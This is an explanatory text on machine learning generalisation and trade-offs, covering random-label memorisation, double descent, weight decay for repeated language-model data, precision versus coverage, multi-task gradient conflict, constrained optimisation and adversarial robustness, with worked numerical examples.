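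They took CIFAR10, a collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so that a photograph of a frog might have the label "truck". They kept the networks and the hyperparameters the same. Random labels have no connection with the images, so there is nothing to learn, and one might expect training to stall. These are the results without weight decay or other measures against overfitting:

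| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | true | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception | random | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | true | 100% | 76.1% |
| Small AlexNet | random | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | true | 100% | 50.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | random | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Guessing at random among ten classes is right 10% of the time. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels, although nobody had tuned its settings for random labels.

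The small Inception network reaches perfect training accuracy with both true and random labels. Its test accuracy is 14 percentage points lower than its training accuracy with true labels, and 90 points lower with random ones. The network has the same capacity in both runs, so capacity can't explain the difference. Many classical guarantees fail here too. They limit the gap between training and test accuracy using a measure such as Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a family of models can match random labels. If the family can match nearly all of them, the limit is too loose to be useful.

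The experiment with random labels counts against the idea that the networks are effectively simple despite their many weights. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a simple family of models couldn't have fitted those labels, so the training error would have been high.

Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted all of them, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks apparently learned whatever real pattern remained and memorised the random labels. A network with zero training error can therefore be useful, useless or anything in between.

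### Double descent

When models keep growing beyond the U-shaped curve, test error often falls a second time. Belkin and colleagues named this double descent in 2019, although others had noticed it earlier. According to *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025), test error tends to be worst around the interpolation threshold, the point at which a model first fits the training data perfectly. For classifiers, *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) puts the theoretical threshold at the number of examples times the number of classes, which is 500,000 weights for CIFAR10. The networks of Zhang and colleagues had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, so they were well past it.

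A model with just enough weights to fit its training data perfectly may have only one way to do so, even if that fit is extreme. For example, only one line passes through two points at x = 1 and x = 1.1, and if one y value is 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, the line's slope changes by 2. A model with more weights than it needs has many perfect fits, and training can end at a less extreme one.

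Linear regression shows the effect exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the variance for p weights and n examples, with p below n, as

σ²γ/(1 − γ), where γ = p/n

and σ² is the variance of the noise in the data. With σ² = 1, the variance is 1 when there are half as many weights as examples, 9 at nine tenths, and 99 at 99 hundredths. Past the threshold, suppose that the program chooses the smallest weights that fit perfectly and that the input features are independent with equal spread. The variance is then σ²/(γ − 1), which is back down to 1 with twice as many weights as examples and to 0.11 with ten times as many.

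Double descent is consistent with dividing error into bias and variance, but it refutes the assumption that variance always rises with the number of weights. The number of weights may be a bad measure of complexity. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) describes an alternative, the effective number of parameters a model uses on test inputs. Past the threshold, adding weights lowers this number, and plotting the error against it turns the double descent curve back into a U. There is still a trade-off, but nobody can infer it from the size of the network.

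*Double Trouble in Double Descent* (d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues, 2020) uses a mathematical model of very wide networks to trace the peak in test error to noisy labels and random starting weights. Averaging the outputs of several networks with different starting weights shrinks the peak. With infinitely many networks, the test error stays constant as the networks grow past the threshold. This suggests that a larger single network improves past the threshold largely by averaging out the effects of its random starting weights.

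Double descent matters less in everyday training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that researchers don't expect to see it with common practices such as early stopping.

### Early stopping

With early stopping, a program checks the validation loss at intervals during training and keeps the weights from the point where it was lowest, even though more steps would have reduced the training loss further.

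Stopping early can help because gradient descent fits some patterns much sooner than others. In the one-weight example, each step multiplied the distance to the optimum by 1 − 5 × the learning rate, where 5 was the curvature of the loss. Now consider a model with two independent weights, with curvatures of 5 and 0.05, trained at a learning rate of 0.1. After ten steps, the high-curvature weight has covered 99.9% of the distance to its optimum and the low-curvature weight only 5%. This is a good time to stop if the low-curvature weight mostly fits noise, but if it fits a weak but real pattern, stopping loses that pattern.

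Zhang and colleagues found a possible benefit from stopping training early on ImageNet. With no other measures against overfitting, test accuracy peaked at 63.2% during training and fell to 59.8% by the end. The 63.2% is somewhat inflated, because they used the test images to pick the best stopping point. On CIFAR10 they saw no benefit.

It can also be hard to tell when to stop training. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) reports that Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent over training time as well as over model size. A program that stops at the first rise in validation loss could therefore miss a later, deeper fall.

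### Weight decay

Weight decay changes what training minimises. In its basic form, it adds ½λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so making a weight larger lowers the total only if it reduces the original loss by more than it increases this penalty. The hyperparameter λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For the one-weight model, the penalty changes the gradient to 5w − 8 + λw and moves the optimum from 1.6 to 8/(5 + λ). With λ = 0.1, w is 1.57. The training loss, measured without the penalty, rises from 0.100 to 0.102, while the loss on the validation pair (3, 4.7) falls from 0.005 to almost zero. With λ = 1, w is 1.33 and both losses are much higher, at 0.28 and 0.25. Only the smaller penalty improves the validation loss here, but with one validation point that is again an accident of the numbers.

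Keeping weights small can generally be expected to help because fitting noise tends to take large weights. The degree-four curve needed coefficients as large as 6.67, while the straight line needed none above 1.

On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues got 99.5% training accuracy and 59.8% test accuracy with no measures against overfitting. Adding only weight decay lowered training accuracy to 90.6% but raised test accuracy to 67.2%. On CIFAR10, weight decay changed test accuracy by less than 2 percentage points and did not always raise it. They concluded that measures against overfitting can help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

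### Do flat minima generalise better?

Training often ends at a good solution even without weight decay or early stopping, and one popular explanation is that the minimum it reaches is flat. A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and sharp if it rises quickly. The loss surface for new data should look like the training surface, but slightly displaced. If the displacement is 0.1, the loss at the training minimum rises by 0.005 where the curvature is 1, and by 0.5 where the curvature is 100.

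Flat minima may also be easier to find because they take up more room. A valley that is twice as wide in each of 100 directions has about 10³⁰ times the volume. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that the volume of flat solutions grows with the number of weights, and uses this to explain the second descent.

The main objection is that flatness depends on how the network is parameterised. In the model y = v × ReLU(ux), the weights u = 1, v = 1.6 and the weights u = 10, v = 0.16 give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well. But the largest curvature of the loss at these minima is 5(u² + v²), which is about 18 for the first pair and 500 for the second. Rescaling the weights in this way can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the model's predictions.

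Rescaling rules out raw curvature as a measure of flatness, but not every other measure. Multiplying the curvature for each weight by the square of that weight gives 12.8 for both u and v, however one rescales them. This invariance alone doesn't show whether such a corrected measure predicts generalisation in real networks.

Zhang and colleagues pointed out that in a linear model with more weights than examples, the curvature is the same at every global optimum, yet some optima generalise far better than others. They looked at the size of the weights instead, because gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the perfect fit with the smallest weights. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this solution had a test error of only 1.2%. Preprocessing the images halved the error to 0.6% but raised the size of the weights from about 220 to 390, so small weights aren't a reliable guide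 to generalisation either. Flatness is still a plausible part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because it doesn't explain the differences between optima in these linear models.

### Language models that see each text once

Overfitting is a much smaller problem when a language model sees each text only once. Each new batch is text that has not yet influenced the weights, so the loss on it, measured before the weights change, is a fair sample of the loss on new text from the same source. The training loss averaged over recent batches is therefore nearly equal to the loss on new data.

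Baron, Berman and colleagues note in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) that large language models have mostly been trained this way. But computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text. They cite a 2024 estimate that training sets would match the total stock of public human-written text in 2026. Developers who run out of new text can reuse old text, but from the second pass on, the model is training on text that has already shaped its weights.

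Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the cost by training hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion weights for up to 16 passes. They added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula, in its simplest form

P × R × N/U,

where R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of weights, U the number of different tokens, and P a constant fitted to the results. The penalty is zero for a single pass and grows faster for large models and small data sets. A more detailed version fits better, and in it each extra pass does more damage than the one before.

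Accounting for repetition changes how best to spend a fixed amount of computing. In one test with 500 million tokens, the Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, gave 700 million weights and 10 passes as the best choice. The formula with a penalty for repetition gave 2.2 billion weights and 3 passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the validation loss was about 3.02 for the smaller model and 2.88 for the larger one.

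### How much weight decay does repeated text need?

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how to get the best model from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, more passes over the text kept lowering the training loss, but the validation loss eventually rose. Making the model larger also stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then tuned the weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes together for each model size.

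| Number of weights | Best number of passes | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

The best weight decay values are 8 to 32 times the usual 0.1. At each step, the optimiser, AdamW, shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. For the model with 300 million weights, that is 0.48% per step at the peak learning rate, compared with 0.03% at the usual weight decay. Over 1,000 such steps, a weight changed only by weight decay would shrink by more than 99%, instead of 26%.

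After tuning, every increase in size lowered the validation loss. The best loss had been about 3.75 with the usual weight decay. Kim and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating from four model sizes, that the loss of tuned models would approach 3.43 as they grew. The largest model could also have failed earlier because it had fewer layers than the one with 600 million weights.

A poorly chosen weight decay is easy to miss. Someone who used 0.1 for every model could conclude that larger models are worse, when the problem is the weight decay. Short trial runs can also mislead, because with strong weight decay the loss falls more slowly for much of training and drops below the loss with weaker decay only near the end.

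Other groups have since found the same tendency. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 257 million weights on 100 million tokens. Its validation loss fell from 3.88 to 3.42 when they tuned weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes together, so the improvement may not be due to weight decay alone.

Lovelace and colleagues isolated the effect of weight decay by raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 and holding the other hyperparameters constant. The overfitting constant P fell by about 70%. In single-pass training, however, the stronger weight decay gave a higher loss at every computing budget. This is expected, because test loss is the sum of training loss and the generalisation gap. When the gap is already close to zero, a worse fit raises the training loss and can barely reduce the gap.

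The best weight decay therefore depends on the run. Baron and colleagues searched for it at 110 combinations of model size, data size and number of passes, using a different optimiser. According to the formula they fitted, doubling the number of passes raises the best weight decay by 58% and doubling the model size raises it by 32%, while doubling the amount of unique text lowers it by 45%. Kim and colleagues found that strong weight decay didn't help in some cases, such as further training of an existing model on mathematical text. All these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm that their fitted exponents hold for models that large.

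The right amount of overfitting also depends on how the network will be used. Kim and colleagues trained several models separately and averaged their outputs. The average usually did best when each model was trained with twice the number of passes and half the weight decay that would be best for a single model. Each model overfitted more, but averaging partly cancelled their errors. For models with 300 million weights, this change lowered the estimated loss for an average of unlimited models from 3.34 to 3.27.

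## When does covering more cases cost precision?

The loss is an average over many cases, so two networks with the same low loss can make very different mixtures of mistakes. Someone who uses a network to detect people, tumours or fraud wants both high coverage (the share of real cases it finds) and high precision (the share of its alarms that are right), but raising one often lowers the other. The size of the drop, and whether it can be avoided, depend on what causes the trade-off.

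### The decision threshold

In this invented example, a camera records 10,000 frames, 100 of which show a person. A network gives each frame a score, and a program flags every frame that scores above a threshold.

| Threshold | Frames with a person found | False alarms | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90 | 90 | 90% | 50% |
| Higher | 70 | 10 | 70% | 87.5% |

The lower threshold flags 100 more frames than the higher one, but only 20 of them show a person. Precision on these extra frames is 20%, which lowers overall precision from 87.5% to 50%.

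Lowering a threshold reduces precision whenever the newly flagged frames show a person less often than the ones already flagged. This is usually so, because a useful score is higher for frames that are more likely to show a person. But if the highest scores went to life-size posters of people, frames with slightly lower scores might show a real person more often, and lowering the threshold would then improve both precision and coverage.

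The better threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* that calling a sick patient healthy is usually much worse than calling a healthy one sick, but exactly how much worse is often unknown. In the camera example, the lower threshold misses 20 fewer people and raises 80 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if one miss is worse than four false alarms.

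#### When people are rarer

Now suppose people are ten times rarer, so only 10 of the 10,000 frames show one. The network and the lower threshold stay the same. The program still finds 90% of the people, which is 9. It still flags about 0.9% of the empty frames, which is about 91 false alarms. Precision is 9/(9 + 91), or about 9%.

The general formula is

precision = cb/(cb + f(1 − b)),

where c is the coverage, f is the share of empty frames that the program flags by mistake, and b is the base rate, the share of all frames that show a person. Precision depends on b even though c and f describe only the detector. At the higher threshold, precision also falls, from 87.5% to about 41%.

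The best threshold can also change. With ten people, the lower threshold catches only 2 more of them than the higher one but still raises about 81 more false alarms. It is now better only if a miss is worse than about 40 false alarms, instead of 4.

A precision figure from a test set therefore holds only for the base rate of that test set. People who build test sets often include extra examples of rare cases to measure coverage more accurately. A measured coverage of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 people in the data, and more than 9 with 10 people. But they then have to recalculate precision for the base rate where the detector will be used.

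### One network for several tasks

Covering more cases often means giving one network more tasks. A car's network might have to find people, read signs and estimate distances using mostly the same weights. Each task has its own loss and therefore its own gradient, and these gradients can point in conflicting directions.

For example, suppose that two tasks share two weights, u and v, and have the losses

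A = ½[(u − 3)² + (v − 1)²] and B = ½[(u + 1)² + (v − 1)²].

Both tasks need v = 1, but task A needs u = 3 and task B needs u = −1. At u = v = 0, the losses are 5 and 1, and the gradients are (−3, −1) for A and (1, −1) for B. Their sum is (−2, −2), so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to (0.2, 0.2). Loss A falls to 4.24, but loss B rises to 1.04.

If training continues, the weights approach (1, 1), where both losses are 2. That is the lowest possible total, but task B's loss is now higher than before training. If each task had its own copy of u, both losses could reach zero. The tasks could still share v, because the same value of v is best for both.

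Researchers usually measure the conflict between two gradients by their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. At the start of the example, it is −2/(√10 × √2), or about −0.45.

A negative cosine between two tasks' gradients doesn't show that the tasks should be separate. At (1, 1) the gradients are (−2, 0) and (2, 0), so their cosine is −1. The cosine is also −1 at any minimum of the sum of two losses where the individual gradients aren't zero, because the gradients have to cancel there.

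#### When joint training helps

Di, Zhai and Xie (2026), in *MTV*, trained image networks on up to four kinds of task. The base task was to match images with their captions. To this they added self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from the images alone (for instance by predicting the features of hidden patches), then locating named objects, and then estimating depth. These are the results for their larger network with 50 million training images:

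| Training tasks | Accuracy on ImageNet | Score for labelling image regions | Error in estimating depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 60.8% | 37.3 | 0.575 |
| + self-supervised learning | 65.4% | 45.5 | 0.501 |
| + locating objects | 67.6% | 47.2 | 0.472 |
| + depth | 67.9% | 49.1 | 0.421 |

Every addition improved all three measures. When Di and colleagues added depth estimation directly to the caption task, accuracy on ImageNet rose, even though depth has nothing to do with the names of things. They suspect that estimating depth makes the network more sensitive to the outlines of objects.

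A few scores fell slightly. In the smaller network, adding depth as the fourth task lowered a score for matching corresponding parts of objects from 25.4 to 24.5. The comparison holds the number of images constant, but not the amount of information or computation. Other trained networks supplied the labels for objects and depth, so each of these tasks added information. Training the smaller network on all four kinds of task took 1.7 times as long as training it on captions alone.

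#### When it does harm

When a network learns several tasks together, a task with many examples can make it less precise on a task with few. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) describes networks trained to predict the hardness of alloys together with other properties, including electrical resistivity. The researchers used about 800 examples for hardness and varied the number for resistivity. They measured fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

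| Resistivity examples | R² for hardness |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.830 |
| 5,000 | 0.866 |
| 10,000 | 0.845 |
| 25,000 | 0.756 |
| 52,388 | 0.668 |

Adding some resistivity data coincided with better hardness predictions, but adding a lot made them much worse. The gradients of the two tasks were almost at right angles, with a slightly negative cosine. The harm therefore probably came less from opposed gradients than from the imbalance in the data, which had more than 65 resistivity examples for every hardness example.

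This result makes it harder to accept a cosine near zero as proof that tasks don't interfere. *TRINITY* (2026), a benchmark for detecting video highlights, found that the gradients of three tasks conflicted early in training before their cosines settled near zero, and concluded that the conflict was negligible. That may be right, but the alloy networks also had cosines near zero. The direct test is to train a separate network for each task and compare the results.

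Two unrelated directions would have a negative cosine about half the time, so a rate of negative cosines near 50% is, on its own, weak evidence that tasks conflict. How negative the values are matters more. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports a negative ratio of 53.8%, apparently the share of measurements with a negative cosine, between writing a report and the clinical tasks trained alongside it. The researchers take this as confirmation of an intrinsic conflict, but the ratio is only slightly above what unrelated directions would give.

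The cosine can also reflect the data instead of the tasks. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) describes a test on SIDER, a chemical data set in which every molecule has a label for every task. Gradient similarity correlated at 0.94 with the measured relations between the tasks, but the correlation fell as the researchers reduced the overlap between the tasks' molecules. When tasks share no molecules, a difference between their gradients may only mean that the molecules are different.

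Some of the apparent conflict between jointly trained objectives may also be due to poor tuning. *Wav2Arrest 2.0* (2025) trained one network to predict cardiac arrest using four objectives at once, and reached an AUROC of at most 0.770. (The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.) The paper attributes this result to conflicting gradients, but adds that an extensive search over hyperparameters and task weights could ease the problem, and that the team lacked the resources to run one.

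### Adding losses together

Training on several goals usually means adding up their losses. With two losses, the total is

L₁ + c × L₂,

where the weight c is a hyperparameter. Weight decay is an example, with the sum of the squared weights as the second loss. A detector could have one loss for missed people and another for false alarms. People expect that raising c a little will lower L₂ a little, at some cost in L₁. Degrave and Korshunova (2021), in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, explain why this often doesn't happen.

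Their argument is about the shape of the Pareto front, the set of networks that no other achievable network dominates. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. On a chart of L₁ against L₂, the ideal is the origin, where both losses are zero, and the front shows how close to it a network can get.

Two quarter-circle fronts run from (0, 1) to (1, 0). One bulges towards the origin, with (1 − L₁)² + (1 − L₂)² = 1, and the other bulges away from it, with L₁² + L₂² = 1. The table shows the values of L₁ and L₂ that give the lowest total on each front.

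| c | Front bulging towards the origin | Front bulging away from the origin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 and 0.55 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.29 and 0.29 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 and 0.11 | 1 and 0 |

On the front that bulges towards the origin, changing c moves the solution smoothly. On the other front, the solution is always at an end, where the network minimises only one of the losses. The balanced point, where both losses are 0.71, is on this front, but no value of c leads to it.

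On the second front, both losses lie between 0 and 1, so squaring them never makes them larger. L₁ + L₂ is therefore at least L₁² + L₂², which is 1. It equals 1 only at the two ends, and is 1.41 at the balanced point, so when c = 1 the total is lowest at the ends. If c is above 1, the total is L₁ + L₂ plus a positive multiple of L₂, so it is lowest at the end where L₂ is zero. If c is below 1, the same reasoning with the losses swapped shows that the total is lowest where L₁ is zero.

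Degrave and Korshunova compare gradient descent on the total to a pebble rolling down a tilted plane. Changing c changes the tilt, but on a front of this shape the pebble always rolls into one of the two corners. The corner it reaches depends on both c and the starting point. If gradient descent moves along the quarter circle, it ends at L₂ = 0 if L₂ starts below c × L₁, and at L₁ = 0 if L₂ starts above it. With c = 2, a run can therefore end at (0, 1), where the total is 2, even though the total at (1, 0) is only 1.

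The shape of the front depends on the network as well as on the losses. Degrave and Korshunova produce both shapes with the same two losses and the same optimiser by changing only how the weights affect the output. Real fronts probably have parts with each shape. Nobody can draw the whole front for a real network, because that would be harder than the original training problem. So a developer would see only that results jump when c changes slightly, and would probably conclude that c needs more tuning.

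If the losses are averages over many cases, a program can balance the two goals by using the network at one end for a random half of the cases and the network at the other end for the rest. Both average losses are then 0.5, which is better than 0.71. But this is a poor solution for a detector, because on every frame the program uses a network that ignores one of the goals.

### Constraints instead of weights

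Degrave and Korshunova propose setting a limit ε on L₂ instead of choosing a weight c. Training then minimises L₁ while keeping L₂ at or below ε. Unlike c, ε has a direct meaning, such as the largest acceptable loss from false alarms. On the quarter circle with ε = 0.5, the solution is the point where L₂ is 0.5 and L₁ is about 0.87.

Some ways of solving this problem bring back the earlier difficulty. A textbook approach is to calculate the right weight for the limit, called the Lagrange multiplier, and then minimise the weighted sum. For ε = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.58, but minimising L₁ + 0.58 × L₂ leads to the end of the front where L₂ is 1, twice the limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Position* that every fixed weight fails on this front, including the correct multiplier.

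In their follow-up post, Degrave and Korshunova let the multiplier change during training. At each step, the network's weights move to reduce

L₁ + λ(L₂ − ε),

and λ rises if L₂ is above the limit and falls if it is below, but never drops under zero. On a front that bulges towards the origin, this works. On one that bulges away, the solution swings back and forth. While L₂ is too high, λ grows, and it is still large when L₂ drops below the limit, so it keeps pushing L₂ down much too far. Then λ shrinks, L₂ rises again, and the cycle repeats.

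The remedy, from a 1988 paper by Platt and Barr, is damping. It replaces λ in each step with

λ + d(L₂ − ε),

where d is a new hyperparameter. With d = 10 and a limit of 0.5, the weight on L₂ rises by 1 when L₂ is 0.6 and falls by 1 when L₂ is 0.4. The weight therefore responds at once, instead of only after λ has had time to change.

Degrave and Korshunova write that damping changes only how fast training finds the solution, but this is true only if there is enough damping. On the quarter circle with a limit of 0.5 and small steps, the damped method settles at the right point only if the damping d is above about 1.5. Ramirez and colleagues also needed enough damping in their version, and with it they recovered the right solution for all the limits they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

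They also compared weights and constraints on a small classification task that required the network to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 values for a fixed weight, spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the probability at 54% or less, and the 6 largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 reached the target. Accuracy was 84% with the constraint, compared with 74% with the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

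Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. Their more practical point is that each new weight needs a complete training run. In another example, where half of a network's weights had to be zero, finding an acceptable penalty took seven runs. The constrained method can do this in one run, and its runs took less than 2% longer.

#### What a constraint can't do

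A constraint holds at best for the training data. A network that keeps false alarms under the limit in training may exceed it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues accept that this weakens their case, but add that penalties have the same problem. Small batches also make the measured violation noisy, so the multiplier fluctuates.

Precision and coverage change in jumps, so gradient descent needs a smooth substitute for them. A model that meets a limit on the substitute may still miss it on the actual precision or coverage.

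Some limits are also impossible to meet. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that keeps growing is often a sign of this.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) instead favours penalties. It calls them much more robust in practice than satisfying constraints exactly, and notes that many theoretical advantages of the exact approach disappear when the problem isn't convex. The disagreement is partly about different aims. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. Someone still has to choose the constraint's limit, and Karl and colleagues argue that people often can't state the right trade-off before they have seen the options. They recommend finding many points on the front first and letting experts choose among them.

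### Accuracy and small changes to the input

A network may also have to handle inputs that someone has altered to fool it. A change to a photograph that is too small for people to notice can make a network confidently give the wrong answer. The usual defence is adversarial training, which searches for the most harmful small change to each training example and then trains the network on the changed version. The network then covers more cases, but it often becomes less accurate on ordinary ones. (Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, so it isn't the same as precision.)

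#### The early theory

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) presents an artificial problem in which this loss is unavoidable. Each case belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature, which is +1 or −1, matches the class 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each almost all noise.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the class plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their average is 0.03 times the class plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses the strong feature.

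If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, they can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03 for class +1, and from −0.03 to 0.03 for class −1. The classifier that uses this average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same attack can move the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, or from −1 to −0.94. Its sign doesn't change, so the simpler classifier is still right 95% of the time.

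Neither a better classifier nor more training data can remove the trade-off, because it comes from the problem itself. After the attack, a case whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an ordinary case of the other class whose strong feature is misleading. A classifier gives both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Misleading cases make up 5% of the ordinary data, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong. Under attack, it can therefore be right on at most a fifth of the cases whose strong feature is right, or 19% of all cases. With 96% ordinary accuracy, the limit is 76%.

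In real experiments, Tsipras and colleagues found that the effect depended on the amount of data. With few training examples, adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. As the number of examples grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a network's error under attack into natural error and boundary error. If a network gets 10 of 100 images wrong without an attack, and small changes to the images can make it get another 25 wrong, its natural error is 10%, its boundary error is 25% and its error under attack is 35%. Their training method, TRADES, balances the two kinds of error.

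#### The trade-off in 2025 and 2026

The theory doesn't show how much precision is lost on photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The fairest comparison is with ordinary networks of exactly the same design, which were available for 90 of the 186. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the most robust network in each group, both on ordinary images and under a standard set of attacks.

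| Data set | Allowed change | Exact matches | Average difference in ordinary accuracy | Most robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 41 | −7.9 points | 93.6% and 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total | 9 | −4.0 points | 95.5% and 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 10 | −14.0 points | 75.1% and 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 30 | −8.5 points | 78.8% and 62.1% |

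(A change of 8/255 means 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The total change is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.)

Bunzel took the accuracies of the ordinary networks from publications and didn't retrain them, so differences in training could account for part of each gap in accuracy. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks in the 8/255 group used extra training data, which could make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. One robust ImageNet network was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but the counterpart was trained with an older recipe. The newest robust networks date from 2024, so these figures describe the state of the art at that time.

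Robust networks now give up less ordinary accuracy than they used to. The robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 averaged 62.6% on ordinary images, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. Over the same years, the best ordinary network rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%. Higher ordinary accuracy doesn't have to come from accepting less robustness. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the 8/255 group beats the group's averages of both 87.5% on ordinary images and 53.4% under attack. Most of the published networks therefore weren't on the trade-off front, where improving one measure means worsening the other.

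Some recent methods lose less ordinary accuracy by training more selectively. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training images that a model misclassifies after an attack makes only a tenth of the allowed change. Weakening the attacks on these images during training hardly affected robustness and could raise ordinary accuracy, whereas weakening them on other images greatly reduced robustness. Wang and colleagues built a training method partly on this finding and report a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than 14 related methods. Because they compared it with other forms of adversarial training, the result doesn't show that a network can become robust without losing ordinary accuracy.

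*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle, but it lists training on additional unlabelled images as a way to improve both sides. This doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues, whose limit applies even with unlimited data but only to their constructed problem. Networks trained on real photographs may be well short of whatever limit applies to those photographs.

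### Has the front moved?

Changing a threshold or a weight c moves a network to another point on the same front. Better data or a better network can move the front, so that coverage rises without loss of precision. A single pair of coverage and precision figures is often not enough to tell which has happened.

Suppose a new detector for the camera finds 80 of the 100 people with 20 false alarms, so its coverage and precision are both 80%. The old detector had 90% coverage with 50% precision at a lower threshold, and 70% coverage with 87.5% precision at a higher one. None of these three results dominates another. The old detector might also have reached 80% on both measures at a threshold in between, so a fair comparison has to test it there. If the new detector instead found 92 people with 40 false alarms, its precision would be about 70%, and it would dominate the old detector at the lower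 threshold.

Even a clear improvement may be due to chance. In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) searched for settings with high precision and high coverage on a credit-risk data set. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees, instead of neural networks. Some settings were on the Pareto front for the validation set but not for the test set, where other settings dominated them.

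More searching made this worse. Feurer and colleagues measured each front by the area of the chart it dominates, so a larger area is better. When they went from 200 random settings to 500, the area on the validation set grew from 0.643 to 0.656. On the test set, the area calculated from the settings that held up best grew from 0.627 to 0.638, but the area from those that held up worst shrank from 0.606 to 0.572. Someone who looked only at the validation set would have seen an improvement, but could have picked a setting that did worse on new data than any from the shorter search's front. The experiment used one data set and a single training run per setting, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

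## Can a text generator be both broad and free of errors?

Precision and coverage conflict in a text generator as they do in a detector. Coverage here means breadth, the share of valid outputs that the generator can produce. A program that only writes "Hello" makes no errors but has almost no breadth. The usual training loss penalises a generator far more for missing valid outputs than for producing wrong ones.

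### Two directions of divergence

Suppose a question has two good answers, A and B, and one faulty answer, F. In the training text, A and B each make up 49.5% of the replies and F makes up 1%. A broad model gives each answer a third of the time. A narrow model gives A 98% of the time and B and F 1% each.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. From the true shares p to the model's shares q, it is

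the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all outputs.

Swapping p and q usually changes the result.

| | Broad model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from truth to model | 0.36 | 1.59 |
| Divergence from model to truth | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Share of faulty answers | 33% | 1% |

The narrow model does badly when measured from truth to model because it almost never gives B, which is common in the text. B alone adds 0.495 × ln(0.495/0.01), or 1.93. The broad model does badly when measured from model to truth because it often gives F, which is rare in the text.

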